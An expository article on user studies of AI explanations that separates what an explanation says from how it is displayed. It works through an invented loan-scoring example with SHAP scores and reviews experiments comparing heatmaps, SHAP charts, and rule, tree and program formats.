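# Presentation and content in user studies of AI explanations

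## What an explanation says and how it is shown

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people. Most current models have too many parameters for anyone to understand by inspection, so researchers write explainers, which are methods that take a model and one of its outputs and return an account of what drove that output. The usual way to test whether an explanation helps people is a user study, in which participants work with explanations while researchers measure how well they do.

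Suppose a bank has a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. A study of this model needs an explainer, participants, a task and an outcome measure. The participants might read twenty applications, each with its explanation, and guess whether the model approved each one. The outcome measure would be the share of correct guesses. A second group does the same task with no explanation, or with the output of a rival explainer. If the first group guesses better, its explanations may have revealed more about the model, or the colours, labels and order of the chart that displayed them may have caused the improvement.

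In a report for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the early experiments (*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2019). Many used college students, and many others used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Most had fewer than 100 participants, though a few had over 600. The explanations included text, statistical graphs, decision trees, colour gradients and rule sets. None of the studies had a control group that received clearly deficient explanations, so it was hard to tell whether participants benefited from the information or just from having something to look at.

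### Kinds of explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector that divides credit or blame for one prediction among the model's input features. Each feature gets a number, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

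LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing a feature attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near a single input. LIME switches the input's features on and off, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

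SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a result from game theory, starts from a base value: the output one would expect from the model without knowing any of the applicant's features. The calculation then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. Since the answer usually depends on the order, a feature's score is its average over all possible orders. The scores satisfy an identity that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

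f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, φ₀ is the base value, and φ₁ to φ_M are the scores of the M features. LIME's default settings do not guarantee this identity.

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Swapping LIME for SHAP can therefore change the information shown even when the chart's design stays the same.

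A saliency heatmap is a feature attribution laid over an image, with each region coloured by its score. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output ("if the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse"). Example-based explanations present other cases, such as a typical member of a class or the training cases nearest to the one being explained. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output ("with one missed payment instead of four, the model would have approved"). Nauta and colleagues give counterfactuals no category of their own, because they hold that a counterfactual answers a different question but still takes the form of one of the other types. Their types follow the format of the explainer's output and include "text", so a standard list of explanation types mixes kinds of information with ways of showing it.

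### What the studies measure

In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants did this for 20 test cases, split evenly between two classes so that blind guessing would score 0.50. The experimenters hid the AI's answer during the test so that participants could not copy it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs this task with counterfactual simulation, in which participants change one attribute of a case to flip the model's prediction.

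In studies of decision accuracy, participants see the model's output and the explanation, then judge something about the world, such as whether the applicant will repay. Researchers measure how often participants are right, or how much they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. An explanation can help participants predict the model's output without helping them make these judgments, or the reverse. For example, a faithful explanation of a bad model should make its outputs easier to predict, but it may not improve the judgments of participants who cannot tell that the model is bad.

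Comprehension questions test whether people can read the explanation itself ("which feature lowered the score most?"). In self-ratings, people report how well they understand the system or how much they trust it, usually on a scale from disagree to agree. These ratings may not match the behavioural measures. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which participants' trust did not make their final decisions more accurate.

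### Informational and computational equivalence

The clearest way to separate content from presentation comes from cognitive science. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) asked why physicists and engineers use a diagram when a paragraph could hold the same facts. They distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if all the information in either one is "also inferable from the other". They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that a reader can draw "easily and quickly" from what either one makes explicit can also be drawn easily and quickly from what the other makes explicit.

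In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, a table of x and y coordinates holds the same information as a graph of the same points, but a peak or a smooth curve is easy to see in the graph and takes work to find in the table. They attribute such differences largely to search and recognition. A diagram puts related facts in one place, while the reader of a list may have to go through it line by line.

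Content, then, is what informationally equivalent versions have in common, and presentation is what can still differ between them.

"Easily and quickly" depends on the reader, as Larkin and Simon recognized. A diagram is close to useless to physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams. Waszek (2023) goes further in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, arguing that such comparisons always rank a representation together with a particular way of using it, never the representation alone. When a bar chart beats a table in an experiment, the result applies to that combination of chart, task and participants, and a ranking found with loan applicants might well be reversed with data scientists. Informational equivalence does not depend on the reader's skill, so a researcher can check it before recruiting anyone.

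A change to an explanation alters its content if a perfect reader, with unlimited time and skill, could answer some question from one version but not the other. Otherwise, it alters only the presentation. The result depends on what other information the reader has. A perfect reader who had the model's parameters could compute any explanation of the model, so no explanation would add anything. It is therefore sensible to give the perfect reader exactly what the participants get, which means the instructions, the case and everything else on the screen.

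### One set of scores, four displays

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) offers SHAP values as its example of a single explanation that designers can turn into bar charts, tables or verbal summaries. An invented case shows how far that holds. The bank's model has five input features, and for one applicant SHAP returns these scores, in points on the 0 to 100 scale:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | −21 |
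| Income | +9 |
| Current debt | −6 |
| Years in present job | +3 |
| Age of account | +1 |

The explanation above is presented as a table. As a bar chart, it has five bars, two pointing left and three pointing right, with the score printed at the end of each. As text, it has five sentences of the form "Missed payments lowered this applicant's score by 21 points". A perfect reader could turn any of these into either of the others, so all three have the same content. Small changes can remove some of that content. If the designer drops the printed numbers from the bar chart, the perfect reader has to measure the bars against the axis and can recover the scores only as precisely as the chart allows. If the sentence becomes "Missed payments strongly lowered the score", the reader can't recover the 21 points from it.

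The waterfall plot, the chart most closely associated with SHAP, also shows the model's output. According to the SHAP documentation, the plot starts at the bottom with the model's expected output, or base value, and moves row by row to the output for the case being explained. If the base value is 70, the plot for this applicant climbs from 70 to 71 and then 74, drops to 68, climbs to 77 and falls to 56. A reader can tell from this whether the model approved the loan, since 56 is below the cutoff of 60. Nobody can tell from the other three displays. The five scores add up to −14, which by local accuracy is the gap between the output and the base value, but that gap fits a fall from 90 to 76 as well as a fall from 70 to 56. The plot adds two numbers, the base value and the output, but either can be calculated from the other and the five scores.

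This would invalidate the comparison in a forward simulation study. The group with the waterfall plot could read off the answer that the experimenters meant to hide, so its lead over the group with the table would not show that charts work better. The problem largely disappears in a decision study, where everyone sees the model's output of 56 anyway. A perfect reader of the table can add back the 14 points to get the base value of 70, if the instructions explained how SHAP scores add up. Whether the two displays have the same content therefore depends on the experiment.

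SHAP's waterfall plot also prints each feature's value in grey beside its name, so the participant sees four missed payments as well as the −21. SHAP's bar plot for a single prediction does the same. The table above omits these values, so unless the application form is also on the screen, a participant with the plot knows facts about the applicant that a participant with the table does not.

### Borderline changes

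Showing only the most important features removes content from an explanation, even if it looks like a change in presentation. In the loan example, the perfect reader who sees only the top three scores cannot tell whether a long-held job helped or hurt the application. Software often makes this cut by default. SHAP's waterfall plot, for instance, shows at most ten rows unless the user changes the setting, and it combines the smallest scores in the bottom row. In the loan example, such a row would read "2 other features: +4", whether the two scores were +5 and −1 or +3 and +1.

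Rounding also removes content, though often none that anyone needs. Rounded to the nearest ten, the five scores become −20, +10, −10, 0 and 0, and the reader can no longer tell whether income or debt had the larger effect. If the study's only question is about the most influential feature, a researcher could fairly treat the rounded and exact versions as equivalent for that purpose, though not in general.

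Sorting the rows by size is pure presentation if the scores are shown, because the perfect reader could have sorted them. If only the names are shown, the order is content, because nothing else gives the ranking.

The same applies to colour. Using red for positive and blue for negative adds no information to a table that already has plus and minus signs. But if every bar in a chart points the same way and only colour shows whether a score is positive or negative, printing the chart in grey removes information. A heatmap shows its scores through colour alone. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) displayed heatmaps in three colour schemes, one of them designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. Such versions are informationally equivalent if each score has its own colour and the reader knows the key. Without a key they may not be, because white in the middle of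 a blue-white-red scale suggests a zero point, and a scheme with no neutral colour does not. Under this definition, some participants' inability to tell two of the colours apart is a matter of presentation, however much it hinders them.

### Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties

Before running any of these tests, researchers need a list of the ways explanations can differ. A common reference point is the Co-12, a set of twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues drew from the literature and grouped under content, presentation and user.

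| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it sets this outcome apart from others |
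| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex its features and their interactions are |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it gives probabilities, and how accurate they are |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with what the user already believes |
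| User | Controllability | How far the user can interact with it |

The scheme's most useful feature is probably its distinction between correctness and coherence. Participants who rate explanations by eye are judging coherence. A heatmap that highlights the animal in a photograph looks right to them, but it is incorrect if the model used the background.

Nauta and colleagues assign each property to its "most prominent dimension", so their division is not meant to be exact, and the perfect reader would classify several properties differently. Both would count composition as presentation. Making an explanation more compact changes only its presentation if an editor shortens the sentences, but changes its content if the editor drops two features. Confidence is in the presentation group, yet adding "the model is 55% sure" to a display tells even the perfect reader something new. Controllability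 can also add content. If a slider lets the user change the applicant's income and watch the score respond, each movement shows a new model output.

Other papers divide the material differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates how a method generates an explanation from the explanation's content, its format and the user's interaction with it. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, restate Nauta and colleagues' groups before proposing to test the components of an explainer one by one. None of these schemes settles whether a given edit changes content or presentation, so an experimenter studying "short versus long explanations" as a matter of presentation still has to check what the short version left out.

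## Why comparing whole explainers does not show what caused a difference

An explainer usually comes with its own way of showing results. SHAP's software draws waterfall plots. For a photograph, LIME highlights the patches that counted towards the label. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, uses the activity in a late layer of the network to lay a smooth heatmap over the picture. Researchers comparing how well explainers help people tend to run each one on the same model and show participants its default output. The explanations given to each group then differ in both content and presentation.

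### Splitting a 12-point gap

Suppose the bank tests two explainers on its loan model. Explainer A comes with a bar chart and explainer B with a list of sentences. In a forward simulation task, participants with A's package predict 72% of the model's decisions correctly, and participants with B's package predict 60%. It is tempting to conclude that A reveals more about the model. Now suppose that someone had also run the two missing groups, by writing A's scores out as sentences and drawing B's as a bar chart:

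| | Sentences | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer B | 60% | 70% |
| Explainer A | 62% | 72% |

Moving from B to A adds 2 points in either column, and moving from sentences to the chart adds 10 in either row. Content therefore accounts for 2 points of the 12-point gap between the packages, and presentation accounts for the other 10.

The original study measured only A's content as a chart (72%) and B's content as sentences (60%). Different combinations of content and presentation effects could produce those two scores. If A's content had scored 70% as sentences and B's content 62% as a chart, content would account for 10 points of the difference and presentation for 2. If they had scored 80% and 52%, A's content would have added 20 points and its chart would have lowered scores by 8. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 12-point difference but doesn't separate the two effects.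 Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the whole explainer caused the difference, but not how much each part contributed.

Null results have the same weakness. If A's content raises scores by 6 points more than B's, but A's display lowers them by 6, the two explainers score the same, and the study reports that the choice of explainer makes no difference.

### When the effects do not add up

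The first table is convenient because each factor has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Here is another with the same two packages:

| | Sentences | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer B | 60% | 63% |
| Explainer A | 61% | 72% |

A's content now has an advantage of 1 point in sentences and 9 points in a chart, an interaction of 8 points. This could happen if the advantage came from the relative sizes of many scores, which people can compare at a glance in a chart but have to hold in memory when reading sentences.

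How much of the 12-point gap comes from content depends on which change is made first. If a researcher starts from B's package and changes the content first, the content adds 1 point and the chart then adds 11. If the researcher changes the display first, the chart adds 3 points and the content then adds 9. Reporting all four cells is more informative than averaging over the two orders, as SHAP does with features. The average would give content 5 points and presentation 7, but readers of sentences gain 1 point from better content and readers of charts gain 9.

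Researchers cannot always show one explainer's content in another's format. LIME's scores for a loan applicant fit into SHAP's bar chart, but there is no obvious way to turn three similar photographs from the training data into a heatmap. In such cases, a researcher who wants to compare the content has to measure it some other way.

### Three comparisons of image explanations

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence score, and one group saw nothing else. Three groups also got a heatmap, each from a different source. Two of the sources were explainers, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation. Extremal perturbation searches for the set of pixels that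 most raises the classifier's confidence in its label. The third source was a program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. A fifth group instead got the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture by the classifier's internal measure.

The pictures came from ImageNet, which covers a thousand categories of animals and objects, or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Average accuracy was as follows:

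| Shown with the picture and label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and object-detection heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the photographs than with Grad-CAM or the object detector. On the dogs, they did significantly worse with the photographs than with the confidence score alone. These averages cover an artificial mix of pictures, a third of which were altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues looked only at unaltered pictures and weighted them by how often each kind occurs in practice, people did best with the photographs on the dogs too.

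They attribute the ImageNet result to content. When the classifier wrongly called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the photographs showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, while heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the photograph group also saw three pictures instead of one coloured overlay, and most people have far more practice comparing photographs than reading heatmaps. All the groups had also seen three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so everyone had some idea of what a lorikeet looks like.

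The comparison between the object-detection heatmap and the other two heatmaps is the closest to a controlled one. All three use the same medium, but the object-detection heatmap contains no information about the classifier. The three did not differ significantly on ImageNet. However, they highlight areas of different shapes and sizes, so their presentation is only loosely matched. Appearance also affected which explainers were tested. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three others, including SHAP, after a pilot because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

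*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six heatmap explainers by forward simulation, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures without heatmaps, and repeated this twice. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

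The ranking of the explainers changed with the task. For a classifier that used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 and the simplest method, which colours each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, scored 1.06. For a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families, the simplest method tied for the best score at 1.13 and Grad-CAM scored 1.10. On a third task, with two fox species, no explainer helped participants do better than the group without explanations.

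Colin and colleagues also included a control group with uninformative explanations, which Mueller and colleagues had found missing from early experiments. This group saw heatmaps made without using the classifier and scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks. Simply having a heatmap therefore can't explain the gains on the husky task. However, the control does not show why Grad-CAM beat the simple method, because the two methods' heatmaps look very different.

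The standard measure of a heatmap's correctness was only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to its usefulness. Visual complexity, which Colin and colleagues estimated by JPEG compression, predicted usefulness better on the husky task, where the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. Those heatmaps may have helped because smooth blobs are easier to read, or because a coarse map was more informative when the answer was a large patch of snow or grass. The data fit both explanations.

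Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, which produces heatmaps that look like drawings of an object's edges. Their 168 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, estimated how often a classifier got each of twelve classes right. Grad-CAM users were off by 18 points on average, about 2 fewer than users of guided backpropagation and 3 fewer than users of LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed metrics.

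The researchers predicted before the experiment that guided backpropagation would do best, because human perception favours edges over surfaces. This hypothesis is about presentation, but better results with guided backpropagation wouldn't have confirmed it, because its heatmaps also differ from the others in what they reveal about the classifier. The groups' instructions for interpreting the heatmaps differed too.

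### Appearance, sparsity and complexity

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* objects that the methods compared in all three studies also varied in visual appearance, sparsity and complexity, so differences in people's performance can't be attributed to correctness alone. It adds that the differences in computed scores were often small, perhaps too small to affect anyone's performance. Its own experiment varies correctness within a single kind of heatmap.

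Some properties of an explanation don't belong neatly to content or to presentation. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a scheme for documenting heatmap methods, includes a property called minimality, which measures how many unnecessary features get a significant score. A sparse heatmap is easier to read, but deleting small scores to make it sparse also removes content. Another property, perceptual correspondence, is closer to pure presentation, because it measures whether the pattern people see reflects the scores without misleading artefacts. A study that compares default heatmaps changes both properties, usually by unknown amounts.

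An explanation can also look impressive when it has almost no content. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce heatmaps that depend on neither the model nor the process that generated its data. They compare these methods to edge detectors, which need no model. In a task like Nguyen and colleagues', a crisp outline from such a method might help people recognise a partly hidden animal while giving them no information about the classifier.

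Combining many studies does not necessarily show what caused a difference. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed them. But a saliency map is nearly always a coloured overlay on an image, so the same content comes with much the same presentation across studies. If each kind of explanation had appeared in many different displays, the effects of the displays might have roughly cancelled out.

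### How often studies vary the display

Surveys give only a rough idea of how often researchers change the display on purpose. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an explanation's content from its presentation. The trust studies it reviews most often varied content by showing a piece of information to some participants and withholding it from others. It names ten studies that looked at interface design instead. Eight of them used different combinations of explanations in different media, so their content may well have changed too. One of the other two compared layouts for example images, such as a grid and a tree, and the other varied how humanlike the system seemed.

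In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed 97 papers with user studies and identified three main research questions. One is what effects different explanations have, which covers both new algorithms and new charts. There appears to be no reliable count of how many XAI user studies vary the display while holding the content fixed, and ten examples from research on trust cannot replace one.

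### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt criticise the habit of treating an explainer as a single system, because a user study that does this may not produce enough detail to show which part caused the explainer's success or failure. They give the example of LIME, which has three algorithmic parts that work independently (feature representation, sampling and explanation generation). Each part has its own settings, and the resulting explanation can be displayed in several ways.

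Sokol and Vogt propose separately evaluating the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the display that shows it, and the communication protocol, meaning the way the system delivers explanations and responds to the user. They compare this to software testing, in which programmers run unit tests on single components, integration tests on groups of components, system tests on the whole program, and acceptance tests to see whether it meets users' needs. For an explainer, computational tests would check whether the algorithm's output is correct, and user studies would assess displays and protocols in a stated context. A new algorithm for counterfactuals would need only computational tests because, in their view, researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly on people.

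The scheme is attractive partly because it exposes explanations that are effective but wrong, which Sokol and Vogt call dangerous. Such explanations will score well in a study that measures only how convincing people find them.

The scheme is a proposal without experimental support, and it works best when the parts barely affect one another. Sokol and Vogt describe the choice of what to present and how to deliver it as "virtually independent" of the method used to extract it. That would be true of the bank's first table but not its second. In the second table, an analyst who had tested A's content in sentences (+1) and the chart with B's scores (+3) would expect 64% from A's package but get 72%. Integration tests are essential to the scheme because they would detect this difference.

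Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, come to a similar view from a theory of teaching. In their framework, Bayesian Teaching, the explainer is a teacher who chooses what to show by predicting what a learner will conclude from it:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ is what the user should come to believe about the model, such as its decision on one applicant. x is a possible explanation, and P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the learner arrives at Θ after seeing it. P(x) is the explanation's prior probability, which designers can use to favour simple explanations. The sum runs over every explanation x′ that the teacher could show. The teacher is therefore more likely to choose an explanation that gives the learner a higher probability of arriving at Θ.

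Yang and colleagues argue that researchers can test the target Θ, the explanation and the model of the learner semi-independently. They also think researchers can evaluate the medium of an explanation "partly independently" of everything else, because ease of processing matters in any task. For instance, people interpret probabilities more accurately as natural frequencies ("3 in 100 borrowers") than as conditional probabilities, and a designer can use that fact whichever explainer produced the numbers. The independence is only partial because the right amount of detail depends on the target and on the users' expertise.

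They disagree with Sokol and Vogt about who should take part in the tests, and argue that every unit test has to be a user study because explanations exist to change what users believe. Both positions seem right about different things. If content is what a perfect reader could infer, researchers can assess it by computation, but they need participants to find out whether ordinary readers infer it.

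Yang and colleagues also suggest checking for independence by crossing several targets with several explanations and seeing whether the targets have the same order of difficulty under every explanation. If the order changes, each pair of target and explanation needs its own test. The bank's second table would pass a similar check despite the 8-point interaction, because A beats B in both displays. The bank would learn which explainer has the better content, but not how much better it is.

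Modular testing could save a lot of work. Ten explainers and ten displays make a hundred combinations but only twenty components, and Yang and colleagues argue that developers needn't test each new combination once they have validated its parts. Skipping those tests is safe only where interactions between explainer and display are small, which someone has to check first.

### What whole-package tests can answer

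A bank that must choose between two products, and will not redesign either, needs to know which one leads its staff to better decisions. Staff will see each product's content only through the display that comes with it, so the bank can compare the products whole by testing them on its own staff and applications. Knowing how much of the difference came from the chart would not change its choice.

Colin and colleagues go further and argue that comparisons are unfair when researchers simplify some explainers' output to make a task manageable. In their view, complexity is an important property of an explanation, and a useful explanation has to balance completeness against understandability. A printout of all the classifier's parameters would be perfectly faithful but unusable, and a simple account might be clear but wrong. Both would do badly in an end-to-end test. On this view, the readability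 of Grad-CAM's heatmaps is a strength of the method, and a test that redrew every heatmap in one style could hide it.

Presentation also deserves study for its own sake. In Sokol and Vogt's example, a digital clock is better for reading the exact time and an analogue one for keeping track of intervals, although the two are equivalent representations. If 10 of the bank's 12 points came from the chart, the bank could keep explainer B and change its display, which is probably cheaper than replacing the algorithm.

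Sokol and Vogt call user studies invaluable and keep whole-system tests in their own scheme, so the disagreement is mostly about what researchers may conclude from them. Different questions call for different tests:

| Question | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which product should the bank use? | Compare the whole packages, with the bank's own staff and applications | Why one did better |
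| Does A's information help more than B's? | Show both in the same display | Whether this holds in other displays |
| Does a chart work better than sentences? | Show the same information both ways | Whether this holds for other information |
| Does the value of the information depend on the display? | Run all four combinations | Whether this holds for other tasks and readers |
| Do the scores reflect what drove the model's output? | Compute it, without participants | Whether anyone can use them |

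Researchers make mistakes when they use a test from one row to answer a question from another. For example, they may find that people did better with A's package and conclude that A reveals more about the model. A developer who believes this may build A's algorithm into a product that presents its explanations in sentences. In the bank's first table, that developer would gain 2 points over explainer B instead of 12, and in the second only 1.

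## Studies that keep the content and change the display

A researcher can test what a chart contributes by computing one explanation and showing it in several ways. The bank would run SHAP once on each application, save the scores, and have a program draw them as a bar chart for one group of participants and write them as sentences for another. If the chart group predicts the model's decisions better, the explainer can't be the reason for the difference, because both groups saw the same scores.

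The versions have to be informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, or the comparison fails. For a quiz, the simplest check is to answer every question from each version alone before recruiting anyone. Take the loan applicant from the earlier example, and a bar chart that prints the five scores and nothing else:

| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature lowered the score most? | Missed payments | Missed payments |
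| What did income and debt contribute together? | +3, for readers who know that the scores add up | +3 |
| Did the model approve the loan? | Cannot tell | No |
| What would happen to the score if the debt grew? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The approval question favours the waterfall group, so the researcher should drop it or print the base value and the output under the bar chart. Neither group can answer the question about a larger debt, because a SHAP score measures only how much the present debt moved the output. That question favours neither group, and the researcher can use it to test whether people draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support.

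When two versions show the same content, a difference in results means that people found one easier to use or misread the other. It isn't evidence that the scores are correct or worth knowing. If SHAP had given the bank wrong scores, both groups would have read the same wrong scores, and the better chart would have been the one people read more accurately.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested three common charts of SHAP values (the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot) on people, most of whom had no training in machine learning. The force plot shows all the scores in one horizontal strip, with the features that raise the output on one side and those that lower it on the other, meeting at the prediction.

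The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant worked with two of the three charts, one for each of two houses, and answered the same nine questions both times. Two basic questions were about which features mattered most or least, four were about the direction of a feature's effect, and three were about additivity, meaning how scores combine. The researchers varied the order of the charts and houses. They recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 267 passed the attention checks.

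They analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of answering correctly. Its baseline was the bar chart with basic questions. Against that baseline the force plot had a coefficient of −0.74 (p < 0.001), and the waterfall plot had one of 0.09, which was not significant. The coefficients are easier to read as probabilities. For a typical participant, midway between the two rounds, they imply these chances of a correct answer:

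| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People scored about 10 points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart on the basic questions, and took longer to answer them. On questions about direction, an interaction of +0.74 cancelled the force plot's disadvantage. People appeared to score about 7 points higher with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart on additivity, which the waterfall plot was designed to convey, but neither of the two model terms that make up this difference was significant.

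People did better in the second round, and the force plot's disadvantage largely disappeared. In that round, people also did slightly better on direction and additivity with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart. Everyone who saw the force plot second had already used a bar chart or a waterfall plot, which may have taught them what to look for. First-round answers are therefore the better guide to how well a chart works for newcomers.

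Participants rated the force plot less informative than the bar chart. A further analysis estimated that the force plot lowered the share of correct answers by 6.2 points, 1.5 of them because participants found it less informative. The 1.5-point estimate deserves some caution because participants gave their ratings after the quiz and may have marked a chart down for having struggled with it.

In a follow-up with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues changed two features of SHAP's designs that they found counterintuitive. The waterfall plot now ran from top to bottom, and the force plot showed positive contributions on the right. Neither change helped noticeably. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the difference was not significant. Scores on the basic questions were a little lower than in the first study, even for the bar chart, whose design had not changed. The new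 participants probably differed slightly from the first group, so small differences between the old and new designs are hard to interpret.

The researchers also asked participants about their familiarity with charts, their enjoyment of hard thinking and their knowledge of AI. These traits had at most small effects on which chart worked best. Across all 546 participants, those who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Collaris and colleagues conclude that their advice, to avoid force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts, applies to all users. This conclusion seems too broad, because the participants were all graduates and rated their own skills.

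### How equivalent the three charts are

Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that the bar chart and the waterfall plot convey different information. They describe the bar chart as showing only the scores, while the other two charts also show a starting base price and the final prediction. Two of the additivity questions asked for features that would put the price above a given amount. Even a perfect reader can't answer those from the scores alone, unless the base price appears elsewhere on the screen. The remaining additivity question, about the combined effect of two features, requires only the rule that the scores add up. The introduction they describe covered the scenario and the 12 features but did not mention that rule.

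Bars and waterfalls may have nearly tied because the waterfall plot is harder to read but its extra information makes up for the difficulty. Collaris and colleagues suggest something similar, that cognitive load may have cancelled the benefit. Or participants may have ignored the base price and picked the features with the longest positive bars, which would often give the right answer with either chart. Printing the base price and the prediction under the bar chart would help separate these explanations. Without that, the study shows that the bar chart did about as well on this quiz with less information, which is still useful to a designer choosing between SHAP's charts.

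Comparing the force plot with the waterfall plot is fairer, since both contain the scores, the base price and the prediction. One would still have to check that every feature has a readable label in both. The two plots also differ in several aspects of presentation at once. Collaris and colleagues note that the force plot is horizontal and the other two charts are vertical, so the layout may explain part of the force plot's poor results.

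Participants scored low on two questions with all three charts. One asked for a "minimal set" of features, and many people seem to have overlooked the word "minimal". Without that requirement, 52% would have been right. The other asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% expected a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime lowers house prices. Leaving out both questions did not change the main results. But the mistake on the second question may matter more than the ranking of the charts to anyone who plans to show SHAP values to the public, because none of the three designs prevented it.

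### Rules, trees and programs

Displays are easier to make equivalent when the explanation is a set of rules, because software can translate rules from one format to another without losing anything. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has more than two missed payments or whose debt exceeds half their income. It could present this as a tree with two branching points, as three if-then rules, or as a table with a column for each combination of conditions. Anyone who read them correctly would reach the same decision about every applicant from all three. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared how well people understood predictive models in these three forms, at a time when most research on such models focused on accuracy.

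Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, presented a simulated self-driving car's policy for driving on a three-lane highway in several forms. They started from a decision tree that encoded the policy, used a template to turn the tree into text, and expressed the same tree as a program of if-else statements. They also wrote a modified version of the text with simpler language and indented lines.

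Their 231 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, predicted the car's next moves in four short clips, then did the task again with one of the four explanations. After each prediction they rated their confidence. The main measure was the change in a weighted score:

score = Σ (c_after × δ_after) − Σ (c_before × δ_before)

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and the sums run over the four clips. A participant who first predicts a clip wrongly with a confidence of 0.6 and then correctly with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4.

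Participants did best with the tree. They got an estimated 1.3 more of the four clips right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. On the weighted score, people with the tree scored an estimated 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher than the modified-text group. But participants rated the modified text more useful than either the tree or the program, and one called the program "functionally useless". Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

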